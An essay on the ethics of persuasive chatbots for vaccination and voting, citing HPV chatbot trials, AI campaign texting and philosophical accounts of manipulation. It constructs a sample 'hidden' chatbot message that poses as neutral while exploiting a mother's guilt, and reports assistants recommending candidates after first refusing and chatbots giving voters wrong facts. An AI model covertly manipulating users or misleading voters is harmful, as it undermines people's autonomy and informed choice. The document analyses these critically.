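# Ethical limits on persuasive chatbots for vaccination and voting

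## Persuasive chatbots and the line between persuasion and manipulation

A persuasive chatbot is a conversational AI system that an organisation deploys to move users towards a particular belief or action, such as vaccinating a child or voting for a candidate. It is a type of persuasive technology, which includes any interactive system designed to change what people think or do, such as a calorie-counting app that awards badges or a pill bottle that flashes when a dose is due. An information chatbot, by contrast, answers questions without favouring a choice, as a nonpartisan voter guide would.

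Somebody wrote the reminder or drew the badge for the app or the pill bottle, and a reviewer could look at all of it before release. Newer chatbots are built on large language models, which are AI models that have learned from a vast body of text. They compose their own replies, so nobody can read every message in advance. This makes it harder to tell whether a given chatbot persuades people or manipulates them, which matters because persuasion is usually acceptable and manipulation usually isn't.

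### How a language model becomes a persuasive chatbot

A persuasive chatbot takes surprisingly little to build. The sponsor, the body that deploys it, decides what users should end up believing or doing. A designer writes instructions for that aim in ordinary language, and the software sends them to the model along with whatever the user types.

Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2025) published their chatbot's full one-paragraph instructions in *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination*. The chatbot was for parents in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom whose children had not been vaccinated against human papillomavirus (HPV), a common sexually transmitted virus that can cause cervical and several other cancers. The researchers instructed GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to "very effectively persuade parents" to get the child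 vaccinated. Its opening message had to mention that parents have many concerns about the vaccine and then name one. Each parent had rated a list of reasons for not vaccinating about a week earlier, and the software inserted the reason that parent had rated highest. The model then had to acknowledge concerns, correct mistaken beliefs, argue for the benefits and keep the parent talking over several turns. A second version added a sentence asking for short, conversational replies. The researchers did not train the model further or script any of its lines.

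At every turn, the software sent the model the same instructions and the full conversation so far, then showed the parent the model's reply unedited. Parents typed about 63 words each on average, and the standard version wrote about 820 in return, with different text for each parent. A clinician later read a random sample of 50 fact-heavy replies and found them all accurate, which is reassuring, though it covers only some of the replies.

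Such instructions set the aim and tone, but the model supplies the facts from its training. A designer who wants more control gives it a set of approved sources.

### Parents, voters and general assistants

Hou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake*, tested a chatbot in Shanghai and Anhui Province that drew its answers from a verified database. The team built the database only from Chinese health authorities' material, and public health experts verified each item. It held facts about infection and the vaccine, prices, clinic locations, and rumours with corrections. When a parent asked a question, the software retrieved the relevant entries and GPT-4 wrote an answer from them, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Parents could talk to an "expert", which gave detailed answers with references, or to a "nurse", which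 gave warm and empathetic ones from the same database. Before the trial, six public health professionals and 20 parents tried the chatbot for two weeks, and the team used their feedback to rework the two roles.

In the trial, 1,051 parents of middle-school girls talked with the chatbot and asked 16,950 questions, nearly a quarter of them about safety and side effects. The typical session lasted under three minutes. To a parent asking about side effects, it must have looked like an information chatbot, and much of the time it worked like one. But its designers built it to increase vaccination as well as knowledge, and that aim makes it a persuasive chatbot.

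US political campaigns bought similar systems for the 2026 midterm elections. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes how campaigns give language models approved material and instructions for engaging voters, then use them to text voters. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, calls himself "personally pretty against AI" but used them after what he said was probably the most complicated decision of his campaign. Convos, one of the firms selling the service, builds bots that draw entirely on a candidate's website, past remarks or talking points, according to KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates*. In Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent*, Convos co-founder Andrew Missey pitched the service as a replacement for the usual campaign text, a "big block of information followed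 by a link".

The best figures on the scale of AI political texting come from *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (Javaid, 2026). A person almost always writes and sends the first text, and the AI takes over if the voter answers. The firm Convos worked with 10 campaigns in 2025, wanted more than 100 in 2026, and had roughly half that number by July. Marty Santalucia, a partner at the rival firm Vector Political, said his firm had sent 2.5 million texts that year and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations. He put the reply rate at 5–10% and said that 10–20% of the people who engage exchange ten or more texts.

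These are the vendor's own numbers, and they seem inconsistent at first. Thirty thousand conversations out of 2.5 million texts is about 1%, far below the reply rate. If every text went to a different person, a 5–10% reply rate would mean 125,000 to 250,000 people replied, and 10–20% of those would be 12,500 to 50,000, a range that includes the 30,000 reported. Santalucia may therefore count only the longer exchanges as conversations, or the firm may have texted many people more than once. Neither figure is defined, so their ratio shouldn't be treated as an engagement rate.

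Vendors describe the bots as a way of listening, and the bots do record what voters care about. Some also try to change voters' minds, and brief AI chats can do this. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* covered research in which such chats moved potential voters in three countries towards the candidate they liked less. Josh Justice, who runs the texting platform Peerly, told Javaid that he does not think it ethical to use generative AI to communicate with voters. He sells the older kind of texting, so he has a commercial reason to say so. Dietram Scheufele, who studies technology and communication at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, has no such stake, and he told Wisconsin Public Radio that the practice was a "slippery slope". He worried because misinformation that responds to events almost as they happen used to be very difficult to spread at scale.

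People asked ChatGPT and Claude how to vote in the midterms, though nobody had deployed either chatbot to win votes. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *‘Who should I vote for?’* (2026) describes Mia Taylor, a Democrat in Los Angeles who photographed her ballot and asked Claude whom to choose. Claude first refused. After she asked for links to well-regarded progressive groups and for help with voting strategically, it advised her to back the incumbent mayor, Karen Bass, over Nithya Raman, a city council member. ChatGPT similarly refused Chris Johnson, a libertarian-minded Republican in Atlanta, until he told it to go by the candidates' voting history. It then suggested Brad Raffensperger for governor. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes Adam Johnson of West Virginia, who spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT. The chatbot said it shouldn't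 tell him how to vote but could measure candidates against criteria he chose.

In all three cases the voter supplied the values and the assistant did the matching, much as a well-informed friend would. But just before election day, McQue (2026) reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong as well as recommending candidates. It's unclear how many people use chatbots this way. A poll in Anchor Change's *voters are using ai to fact check* found that only 9% of voters had ever used AI tools to learn about politics or make a voting decision.

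An assistant can sway a voter even if no sponsor wants it to. Rafael Batista, a behavioural researcher at Johns Hopkins, told NPR that a chatbot might select information that reinforces a person's existing leaning, leaving them more confident without having learned much. Sponsors may also influence chatbots indirectly. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that campaign strategists have begun publishing more material online in formats that chatbots favour, such as bullet points.

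### Persuasion, manipulation and coercion

Persuasion is influence, by argument or other means, that a person can recognise as influence and that leaves their options open. Manipulation is hidden influence that bypasses a person's ability to decide for themselves. Coercion removes the choice, usually through a threat that leaves only one sensible option. Each term has competing definitions, under which chatbots would be classified differently.

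According to *Two ethical concerns about the use of persuasive technology for vulnerable people* (Jacobs, 2019), bioethics has mostly used a narrower definition of persuasion, which counts only influence by reason and argument. Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, who wrote a standard textbook in the field, say persuasion requires the listener to come to believe something on the merit of the reasons another person gives. In this scheme, coercion is at the opposite end from persuasion, and all influence in between is manipulation.

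This view has considerable merit, because someone who gives reasons treats the listener as able to judge them and reject bad ones. But the middle category is too broad, since it groups a doctor's worried tone of voice with a confidence trick. Chatbots make the problem worse because every reply has some tone. The nurse in the Chinese trial drew on the same database as the expert but answered more warmly, and on the narrow view that warmth is suspect. By that standard, nearly every health chatbot and nearly every nurse manipulates, so the term is of little use to a reviewer.

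Jacobs therefore allows non-rational means, including framing, defaults, appeals to emotion or authority, and even peer pressure. These count as persuasion if they meet three conditions. The influence must not significantly block or burden any option. The person must be aware that someone is influencing them on purpose, and how. The influence must also serve the person's best interests and fit their own goals.

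The last condition, on interests and goals, concerns whether the influence benefits the person, while the conditions on open options and awareness concern how it works. The benefit is easy to judge for an app that somebody installs to eat better, and Jacobs confines her article to cases of that sort, where users would reasonably consent to both the ends and the means. A campaign chatbot is outside that range. Voters are deciding in the election whether the candidate would serve their interests, so on her definition nobody could say whether the chatbot persuades without first settling that question. It seems better to leave the user's interests out of the definition and ask about them separately.

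Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decision by targeting and exploiting weak points in how they decide. Influence is covert if the person isn't conscious of it and couldn't easily become conscious of it by trying to work out what was affecting them, and someone who discovers it afterwards feels played. A manipulator can lie, since a planted false belief steers people without their knowledge, but can also exploit desires or mental shortcuts, such as the urge to do what everyone else does.

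Susser and colleagues consider a nutrition label acceptable, but they call it "plausibly manipulative" for a cafeteria to put the salad at eye level to get people to eat it. They argue that an open guilt trip is not successful manipulation, because once people know about an influence they can weigh it like anything else. I think this is the weakest part of their account, because in ordinary family life people can know exactly how someone is guilt-tripping them and give in anyway.

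Jacobs adopts this definition of manipulation but holds that manipulation is always impermissible. Susser and colleagues say that calling something manipulative identifies a harm to the person's autonomy, which a greater benefit might outweigh. A vaccine that prevents cancer is a very strong candidate for such a benefit. But a health agency that permits itself hidden influence whenever the benefit is large enough also estimates that benefit itself, and parents cannot object to influence they don't know about.

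### One vaccine message, three ways

Suppose a US county health department runs a chatbot, and the mother of an 11-year-old girl tells it she is unsure about the HPV vaccine. The medical facts below come from the official leaflets that Sehgal and colleagues gave their comparison group.

In the version that gives reasons, the chatbot says, "I'm the health department's chatbot, and the department wants children vaccinated. HPV causes nearly 36,500 cancers a year in this country, and the vaccine can prevent 90% of them. A sore arm or a headache is common afterwards. Severe allergic reactions are very rare."

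In the version that appeals to fear, the chatbot says, "I'm the health department's chatbot, and the department wants children vaccinated. Statistics often don't persuade people, so I'm going to describe a scene instead. Imagine your daughter at 35, in a hospital gown, asking why she never got the shot. You can still say no."

In the hidden version, the chatbot tells a mother: "Hi! I'm a neutral guide, here to help you make up your own mind. So many moms tell me they lie awake wondering if they've done enough. They feel such relief once the appointment is booked." The department has in fact told the chatbot to raise bookings and given it a survey in which this mother wrote that she often feels she is failing as a parent.

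| Version | Narrow view | Jacobs | Susser and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons | Persuasion | Persuasion, if vaccination fits the mother's interests and goals | Persuasion |
| Fear | Manipulation | Persuasion, on the same condition | Not manipulation, because it is open; not persuasion, because it is no argument |
| Hidden | Manipulation | Manipulation, never permissible | Manipulation, which a greater benefit might justify |

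The fear version is unusually candid. The disagreement grows if the chatbot drops the sentence about trying a picture. The mother would still know what the department wants, but she might not notice how the image influences her. Jacobs requires awareness of the mechanism, so the message may no longer count as persuasion. Susser and colleagues still wouldn't call it manipulation, because the mother could easily notice the influence if she stopped to think. Whether she can recognise the influence is the more practical test, because no designer can guarantee what a user will notice.

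A fear message that passes this test can still be a bad idea. Several parents in *Understanding HPV vaccination communication needs of parents of Turkish and Moroccan origin*, a study from the Netherlands, felt that official messaging was coercive or fear-driven, which made them distrust the vaccine. They were using "coercive" loosely. A chatbot that only talks has few ways to coerce anyone in the strict sense, unless its sponsor controls something the user needs, such as a school place, and has the chatbot threaten to withhold it.

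Real systems don't always fit the table neatly. Before the chat began, Sehgal and colleagues showed parents a screen that described AI as "neutral and nonjudgmental", although the chatbot's written instructions were to persuade. The chatbot then raised the parent's own top-rated worry as something that some parents worry about. In the researchers' defence, the parents had consented to take part in a study that an ethics board had approved, the screen told them the chat would cover topics from their earlier answers, and the replies favoured the vaccine so plainly that an attentive parent could tell. The chatbot therefore probably doesn't belong in the hidden row. But the word "neutral" misled parents about whether the chatbot was trying to persuade them, which was what they most needed to know in order to discount its advice. A health department that showed the same screen before a live chatbot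 would have a much weaker defence.

Defining manipulation as intentional also fits language models poorly. An assistant that mirrors a voter's leanings may influence the vote in a way the voter can't see, but because nobody intended this, it isn't manipulation on Susser and colleagues' account. The sponsor of a persuasive chatbot intends the outcome but not each tactic, and a model instructed to be very effective may use a hidden tactic that no human chose. If only deliberately chosen tactics counted, a sponsor could avoid responsibility by never reading the transcripts. It makes more sense to hold sponsors and designers responsible for whatever their instructions can be expected to produce.

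## Why vaccination and voting raise the stakes above selling

Before anyone writes instructions for a persuasive chatbot, its sponsor has to decide whether to use one at all. Selling is a useful comparison because companies constantly persuade people to buy things, and hardly anyone thinks they should stop. Schneier and Wanless (2020) observe in *Should There Be Limits on Persuasive Technologies?* that democracy and the market economy both depend on persuasion. If a chatbot may persuade someone to buy running shoes, why shouldn't it persuade them to get vaccinated or to vote?

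The usual answer is that more is at stake. Spelled out, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Vaccination and voting affect people other than the person who decides.
2. Both are hard to reverse.
3. Parents often decide about vaccination for a child, who bears the consequences.
4. Vaccination is a medical act, which requires informed consent.
5. Citizens share political power by voting, and each is entitled to an equal share.
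6. A person whom a chatbot misleads about either can't get a refund or use most of the other remedies that protect consumers.

So a sponsor needs a better justification for persuading people about vaccination or voting than for selling them something.

### How well the premises hold up

How much a vaccination affects other people depends on the vaccine. Measles spreads so easily that a community needs almost everybody to be immune to prevent outbreaks. The HPV vaccine also protects future sexual partners, though the benefit to them may be years away. A tetanus shot protects only the person who gets it, since tetanus doesn't pass between people.

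A vote always concerns others, because the winner helps make laws for everyone, including those who voted the other way. One ballot almost never decides an election, but a sponsor wants to sway many. In *Algorithms, Manipulation, and Democracy*, Christiano imagines an online recommendation with a .001 percent chance of producing a purchase and says that showing it to 10 million people would produce ten thousand purchases. The correct figure is a hundred, and he probably meant a probability of 0.001, but either way small effects add up across a large audience. A few hundred extra sales matter to hardly anyone but the seller, whereas George W. Bush won Florida in 2000, and the presidency with it, by 537 votes.

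Decisions about vaccination and voting can be hard to reverse. A vaccination can't be undone, while a parent who refuses can still agree later. But lasting harm from the HPV vaccine is very rare, and a cancer it would have prevented isn't reversible either, so this difference may not justify more caution about persuading parents to vaccinate than about leaving them alone. A vote stands until the next election, which for a US senator is six years away.

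The usual objection to health campaigns is that they are paternalistic, meaning that they interfere with people's choices for their own good. That objection may apply to a chatbot that urges a man to get his own flu shot, but the case is different when children are involved. A chatbot that urges a mother to vaccinate her daughter is meant to benefit the daughter rather than the mother. This makes the persuasion easier to justify, but it also makes any mistake harder to excuse, since the girl takes no part in the conversation.

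Brown (2025), in *‘Sneaky’ Persuasion in Public Health Risk Communication*, explains that clinical care requires informed consent because doctors do things to patients that could otherwise count as assault or battery. Doctors must therefore first disclose what the patient needs to know, which under UK case law includes any risk that a reasonable person in the patient's position would consider significant. Public health communicators have no such legal duty. Brown's examples are advice to eat five portions of fruit and vegetables a day or to exercise for 150 minutes a week, neither of which involves doing anything to the person advised.

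A vaccination chatbot can't give the injection, and a nurse will still ask a mother for her consent, but she may have already made up her mind in the chat. If the chatbot left out a risk, she will arrive without knowing about it, and the nurse will have no particular reason to check. A sponsor that wants people to book appointments should therefore meet the clinic's standard of disclosure in the chat.

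Consumers have some protection against persuaders who mislead or pressure them. Schneier and Wanless note that the US Federal Trade Commission requires truthful claims about products, and that people can contest a contract if someone abused a position of power to pressure them into it. Health authorities face fewer limits. Oxman, Fretheim and colleagues (2022), in *Health communication in and out of public health emergencies*, give the example of the flu drugs Relenza and Tamiflu. The Food and Drug Administration made the manufacturers state on the label that nobody had proved that the drugs reduced complications of flu, but the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention could claim that they reduced complications and saved lives.

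Some countries compensate people for vaccine injuries, but not for bad advice about vaccination. Voters have even less recourse. According to *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, scholars first worried about online manipulation in commercial advertising, so they proposed updating privacy and consumer protection rules. Those rules give little help to someone who voted for a senator because of a misleading text, since she bought nothing and can't take back her vote.

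Voting rests on a premise of equal power that selling lacks. Nobody thinks it unjust in itself that a rich customer buys more shoes, but it would be unjust if he had more votes. Christiano thinks citizens should have equal shares of effective power over their society, and would accept an inequality only if it gave the less powerful more power than they would otherwise have.

Even if every premise were true, high stakes wouldn't be a reason to avoid persuading people. Failing to persuade a hesitant mother may seriously harm her daughter, whereas a shoe shop's lost sale harms only the shop. The argument therefore supports requiring more of a sponsor before it deploys a persuasive chatbot in either field, but not a general ban.

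### The gambling objection

Plenty of selling has higher stakes than some vaccinations and some votes. Suppose an online casino's chatbot can see that a customer has lost $4,000 this month, and it offers him free spins if he makes a deposit tonight. He may lose his rent money, which would hurt his children too, and nobody will refund him. A tetanus booster or a vote for an unopposed town councillor seems trivial by comparison. Cigarette marketing is another example. Schneier and Wanless recall that the public relations pioneer Edward Bernays hired women to smoke in New York's 1929 Easter parade to link smoking with women's emancipation. That was commercial persuasion about the body, and it encouraged a habit that kills many long-term smokers.

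Christiano describes a frightened patient who believes he needs urgent treatment to stay alive, knows little about medicine and has to choose quickly. A privately run recommendation system is set up to sell him the most expensive option. The patient is highly vulnerable to manipulation, but Christiano notes that a conscientious doctor could present the same options to him without manipulating him. The problem is a seller with conflicting interests who is willing to exploit the patient's ignorance.

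Selling should not be treated as the lesser matter in every case, because a casino's chatbot may do more damage than a campaign's. For commercial and non-commercial chatbots alike, a reviewer should look at who bears the harm and whether anyone can undo it. Greater damage by the casino's chatbot would be a reason to restrict the casino, but it would not excuse the campaign.

The casino also profits when the customer loses, while a health department generally gains nothing from a mother's bad decision. Christiano makes a similar distinction between kinds of nudges, which steer people by how a choice is presented, without removing options. Paternalistic nudges are meant to serve the people they steer, while commercial ones generally serve the company. He considers politics an intermediate case because activists may sincerely believe that their candidate would be good for voters while also acting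 out of self-interest.

### What evidence can settle

The evidence favours most routine childhood vaccines. Oxman and colleagues say that the benefits of the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine clearly outweigh its disadvantages. Persuading and informing may differ little here, because clear and balanced information already favours the vaccine. With breast cancer screening, however, it isn't clear for some women that the advantages outweigh the disadvantages, and material meant to raise attendance differs substantially from material meant to help a woman decide. A sponsor can't claim the stronger justification for persuasion just because its chatbot is about health. A chatbot promoting a new vaccine with little evidence behind it might be closer to the screening case.

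Evidence can't settle how someone should vote the way it can settle some vaccination decisions. Research can estimate what a tax plan would do to wages, but two people who accept the same estimate can still disagree about whether the plan is fair. A campaign represents one side, so it can't claim, as a health department can with parents, to be leading people towards the choice that good information supports.

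In *Sophistry on Steroids?*, McKenna doubts that the health case is so straightforward. He imagines a new vaccine that has passed its regulatory checks and needs uptake above 95% for herd immunity, when enough people are immune that an infection can't spread easily. Officials use a persuasive chatbot to reach that level. Even if everyone had agreed beforehand that such chatbots are acceptable only if their claims are true and their sponsors well-intentioned, people who distrust the vaccine would deny that this one met those conditions. McKenna concludes that such conditions are unlikely to resolve political disputes and will probably start new ones about the chatbots themselves.

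This is probably right as a prediction, but it's weaker as a reason to give up on conditions, because people can dispute a fact without making it a matter of taste. Researchers publish vaccine trials, outsiders check them, and authorities sometimes change their recommendations as a result. Oxman and colleagues suggest that an authority should persuade only if it is confident that most well-informed people would agree with its justification. The authority would have to judge who counts as well informed, which is an obvious weakness, but it can publish its reasoning for others to criticize. An election campaign couldn't attempt this test, because well-informed people vote for different candidates, and societies hold elections partly to find out how many prefer each.

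### Should health authorities persuade or only inform?

A health authority needs more than good evidence for a vaccine to justify pushing it. The first reason to do so is that people's choices about infection can harm others and burden hospitals. Oxman and colleagues add that most people want clear messages they can act on, and that not everyone wants to study the justification. Detailed information can also widen inequalities if some people are less able to find or use it. In their view, persuasion is easier to justify when the risk and the effects on others are greater, and harder when there is more uncertainty.

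They propose nine principles for deciding whether to persuade, and several could rule out a chatbot before anyone designs it. The authority has to ask what is known about the effects of the message as well as the vaccine, whether the message reflects the values of the people it affects, and whether it would be unfair to disadvantaged groups. It should also consider effects beyond this year's uptake. If officials play down uncertainty about side effects and some turn up later, parents may trust the next vaccine less. *The use of persuasion in public health communication* (Rossi and Yudell, 2012) reviews the ethical objections and likewise finds persuasion problematic in some circumstances but not intrinsically.

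Brown, replying to Rossi and Yudell among others, thinks these defences rely on the narrow definition of persuasion, which makes persuasion look respectful from the start. But persuaders choose reasons for their effect. She borrows McKenna's example of Craig, whose doctor talks at length about the benefits of assistive technologies for his condition but says little about their downsides. Even if everything the doctor says is true, Craig gets a distorted picture. Brown thinks public health communicators should give an accurate and balanced account of the evidence the recipient would find relevant.

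Brown's argument depends on what people expect. Customers expect a used-car salesman to play up the car's good points, but someone selling a car to a good friend ought to be more candid. Public health information often resembles what a patient would hear in a consultation, with neutral language and a few numbers, so readers assume that it includes whatever they would want to know. Brown accepts that some people expect a sales pitch from health officials. When expectations are unclear, she thinks officials should lean towards balance, because misleading someone who expects honesty is worse than being honest with someone who expects a sales pitch.

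This applies more strongly to chatbots than to posters. A chatbot that answers a mother's questions about side effects one at a time resembles a consultation, so she has good reason to expect balance. But Brown mainly objects to persuasion that looks like information, and a chatbot that begins by saying the health department wants children vaccinated is open about its purpose. Brown doesn't claim that persuasive communication is generally impermissible. She also lets informative messages include recommendations, so her preferred chatbot could still tell the mother to get the vaccine.

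Under both positions, a chatbot may recommend the HPV vaccine but should not conceal a well-documented serious side effect. They differ on what the chatbot should try to achieve. A persuasive chatbot succeeds when the mother books the vaccination, while one built to Brown's standard succeeds when she understands the evidence, even if she then declines.

Brown thinks persuasion is unlikely to be justified when it concerns the recipient's own health, and most likely to be justified when other people face large harms. In the HPV case, a mother is being persuaded about her daughter's health, so the case for only informing her is weaker than it would be for an adult's own screening. Because the vaccine is so well supported, a health authority may openly try to persuade parents, provided it tells them the risks as well as the benefits and accepts that some will refuse.

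### From correcting an error to overcoming a refusal

How far the chatbot may go depends on what the parent already believes and has decided. A father who thinks the HPV vaccine could give his son HPV is mistaken, because it contains no live virus, and telling him so leaves him better able to decide. Even Brown's standard allows this. But parents can also overestimate the vaccine. Some may think a vaccinated girl will never need cervical screening, and correcting them makes the vaccine sound less impressive. A chatbot that corrects only the errors that stop people booking is persuading them, whatever its sponsor calls it. Reviewers can check for this by typing in a few errors that overstate what the vaccine does and seeing whether the chatbot corrects them.

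Other parents have decided to vaccinate but haven't got round to it. A reminder, or help finding a clinic that opens on Saturdays, gets them what they already want. Christiano takes a similar view of employers that enrol workers in a pension unless they opt out. He thinks this manipulates the people who stay in through inertia, but usually not wrongfully, because they end up with what they would have chosen under better conditions. For a chatbot, it is important that the parent really did decide, because a mother who says "sounds good, thanks" may just be ending the conversation. Parents should also be able to stop the reminders easily if they change their minds.

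A considered refusal is a much harder case. Suppose the mother has read the leaflet, asked her doctor about side effects and understood the answers, and she still says no. Her consent wouldn't mean much if the department accepted only a yes. The department could reply that her daughter hasn't refused anything, and that a few more messages are a small burden compared with protection against cancer. That reply is strong enough to justify checking whether the refusal rests on a mistake, and perhaps asking once whether she would like to hear why the department disagrees.

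It doesn't justify a chatbot designed to wear down people who have made up their minds. A nurse can press the point only until she has to see another patient, but a chatbot can keep going at almost no cost.

A measles outbreak would strengthen the case for pressing parents harder, since an unvaccinated child may then endanger classmates. Oxman and colleagues think an emergency can justify persuasion despite important uncertainties, as long as officials acknowledge them. But if the danger makes refusal unacceptable, a government can require vaccination for school attendance. That seems more honest than having a chatbot keep asking until parents agree, because people can see the rule and challenge it.

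### Campaign speech and political equality

Political campaigns start with a strong presumption that persuasion is acceptable. In *Artificial Influence*, Burtell and Woodside (2023) quote US Supreme Court justice Antonin Scalia on democracy: "Persuade your fellow citizens it's a good idea and pass a law." They note that candidates hold debates to win voters over, and that political advertising before the 2020 US election cost more than $14 billion. Voters know that candidates want their votes, so a campaign chatbot that says whom it works for is in much the same position as Brown's used-car salesman, from whom nobody expects balance. Rival campaigns can also answer it. Officials enforcing a ban on political persuasion would answer to a government seeking re-election.

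These reasons hold even if the campaign is wrong about everything. But they were developed for speech between people, and automation might change the balance of power.

Christiano worries that equal votes don't give people equal power unless they also have the information to use those votes. He compares a voter without it to someone who has a car but doesn't know how to drive it or where to go. People start with what they pick up without trying at school, at work or from friends, and they stop collecting information when more of it no longer seems worth the trouble. He imagines a society of employers and employees. The employers learn about law and politics because their businesses depend on both, and they learn more by talking to one another. The employees do simple jobs without unions, learn little about politics at work, and mostly talk to people in the same position. They end up less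 able to tell good political messages from bad ones, even though nobody in the model is innately cleverer than anyone else.

Sending messages also takes money and expertise, which better-off people mostly supply, so they can target people who have different interests and are less able to judge what they receive. Christiano calls the whole account extremely speculative, and he was writing about targeted messages and recommendation systems, before campaigns could buy chatbots like today's.

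Those chatbots might narrow the gap. A candidate with little money can now hold text conversations that would once have needed many volunteers, and a voter can ask an assistant to explain a bill that nobody at work ever mentions. Burtell and Woodside fear that chatbots could widen it instead, because if companies sell effective persuasion to anyone who pays, money might be all a campaign needs to persuade large audiences. They also warn that AI could remove nearly all humans from campaigning. Volunteers are slow and expensive to organise, but they also act as a check, because a candidate whom nobody wants to campaign for has trouble reaching voters at home.

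McKenna's paper replies to the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who thinks AI will be significantly more persuasive than people and will likely cause serious political and social problems as a result. McKenna finds this alarmist. He cites experiments in which AI was about as persuasive as humans, or somewhat more so when it had personal details about its opponent, and he argues that people are naturally alert to signs of bad intentions. The experiments used GPT-3 and GPT-4, which are now old, so they are weak evidence of how persuasive current models are. But McKenna's own worries don't depend on AI being more persuasive than people. He also sets aside lies and misinformation, and asks what could be wrong with chatbots that give genuine arguments for conclusions their sponsors accept.

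McKenna doesn't think it is irrational to change your mind because a chatbot gave you a good argument. He is undecided about a worry he takes from John Stuart Mill, that a society which gets its arguments from AI might lose the ability to understand more than one side of an issue. He compares AI persuaders to the Sophists, teachers in ancient Greece known for arguing any side for pay. People rely on one another to come up with arguments on different sides of a question, in what he calls a marketplace of arguments. His main objection is that anyone able to produce arguments in enormous numbers could dominate that marketplace, and only a few companies have the resources to build the models. This could distort public debate even if the companies meant well.

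McKenna's objection applies better to the companies that build models than to campaigns. Opposing campaigns can both rent chatbots, so they remain about as unequal as their budgets already made them. The supplier has more power because it could refuse to serve one side or quietly bias the chatbot's replies.

Burkell and Regan (2019) object that messages built on detailed personal profiles can undermine voters' autonomy, because people form preferences partly while deciding, when their surroundings can trigger unconscious biases. They favour regulation that also respects free political speech. A campaign can meet much of this objection itself by keeping personal profiles out of its chatbot.

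In *What's Wrong with Automated Influence*, Benn and Lazar (2021) argue that objections about privacy, exploitation and manipulation are more convincing when they concern the structure of society than when they concern one party's dealings with another. Christiano's objection about inequality is also structural, so a reviewer could read every transcript from a campaign's chatbot and find nothing wrong. It would be odd to deny one candidate a tool because campaign finance is unequal, particularly while the opponent keeps using it. Legislatures are better placed to address this inequality, for example through spending rules that bind everyone, or through Christiano's proposal to strengthen unions and other associations that can speak for working people.

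### Political aims and who may pursue them

Election offices, unlike campaigns, aren't supposed to take sides, so an aim that is fine for a campaign can be wrong for an election office.

| Aim | Campaign | Election office | Developer of a general assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informing voters | Yes, labelled as campaign material | Yes | Yes |
| Raising turnout | Yes, including only among supporters | Yes, if it treats all voters alike | Yes, if it treats all voters alike |
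| Changing the choice of candidate | Yes, openly | No | No |
| Discouraging voting | No, apart from an open boycott | No | No |

Informing people is the easiest of these to defend, and a good voter guide gives them some of the knowledge that the employees Christiano describes never pick up at work. The label "informing" matters because a campaign chooses what to tell people. A chatbot is persuading voters if it accurately describes a candidate's three most popular policies but changes the subject when someone asks about the fourth.

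A reminder to vote helps whichever side the recipient favours, so encouraging turnout can favour one side. Christiano notes that canvassers already go back to people they want to remind and skip the opponent's voters. Software can do this far more precisely, and he uses the term "digital gerrymandering" for attempts to nudge people with chosen characteristics to vote. For a campaign, this is ordinary campaigning with better tools. But an election office that sent reminders only to neighbourhoods that lean towards the governing party would be abusing its position, even if every message was accurate and polite.

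Christiano thinks persuading people to vote for a candidate is fully legitimate when activists acknowledge both the interests they may share with voters and those that may conflict. A campaign chatbot can do that by saying whom it works for and that the voter may have reasons to disagree. An election office can't promote a candidate, because it has to count both sides' votes. The developer of a general assistant shouldn't use it to promote one either, because people who ask ChatGPT or Claude about a ballot want help, and rival candidates have no comparable way to reach the same people and reply. The developer's executives can still endorse anyone they like under their own names.

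Discouraging people from voting differs from trying to win them over, because a voter who stays home gives up the equal share of power she would keep if she switched sides. The best counterexample is a boycott, which opposition parties sometimes call when they believe the government has rigged an election and don't want to lend it legitimacy. Arguing openly for a boycott is legitimate political speech, and a chatbot could do it.

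A campaign might use a chatbot to tell the other side's supporters that all politicians are the same, hoping that they won't vote. This intent can be hard to spot from the messages alone, because ordinary criticism of an opponent also keeps some people at home. Reviewers should ask how the campaign measures success. If it counts an opponent's supporter who stays at home as a success, it shouldn't deploy the chatbot.

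## What persuasion ethics guidelines require of designers

Once a sponsor has an acceptable aim, a designer has to decide how to pursue it with the chatbot. Researchers have written guidelines for such decisions since the 1990s, mostly for software, dashboards and advertisements. Nearly all forbid lying, but they differ in which chatbots they would allow. The older ones were written on the assumption that a person chose each message.

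### Eight principles from 1999

Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander (1999), in *Toward an Ethics of Persuasive Technology*, proposed the first set of principles for the field while working at Stanford's Persuasive Technology Lab. They divide any act of persuasion into motives, methods and outcomes, because one of these can be wrong while the others are fine. Suppose three people urge a stranger to eat more fruit and vegetables. One wants him to be healthier, another wants to sell produce from the family farm, and the third secretly hopes he'll eat something rotten and get sick. All three intend to change his diet and might use the same words, but their motives differ. The first person's method would still be wrong if she played on exaggerated fears. She would not be responsible for the outcome if the stranger died of a rare allergy to kumquats, but she would be if the allergy were common.

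Their eight principles are, in order:

1. The intended outcome must be one that would still be ethical if a person did the persuading, or if it came about without any persuasion.
2. The creators' motives must be ones that would be acceptable behind more traditional persuasion.
3. The creators must consider, deal with and take responsibility for all reasonably predictable outcomes.
4. They must make sure that the technology respects users' privacy at least as much as they respect their own.
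5. Technology that passes a user's personal information to a third party needs close scrutiny.
6. The creators should disclose their motives, methods and intended outcomes, unless this would significantly undermine an otherwise ethical goal.
7. The technology must not misinform people in order to persuade them.
8. The creators should never try to persuade anyone of something they would not consent to be persuaded of themselves. This is the golden rule of persuasion.

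To apply the first principle, a designer can imagine a person doing the chatbot's job. A volunteer could hold one of a campaign's text conversations but not 30,000, and Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander think persuasion that would be impractical without technology deserves closer scrutiny. They admit that the fourth principle is weak, because a designer who cares little about his own privacy can easily satisfy it. To illustrate the fifth, they compare a sink that scolds a child for leaving the water running with one that tells a restaurant owner which employees washed their hands. The child's sink is less likely to invade anyone's privacy because it reports only to the child.

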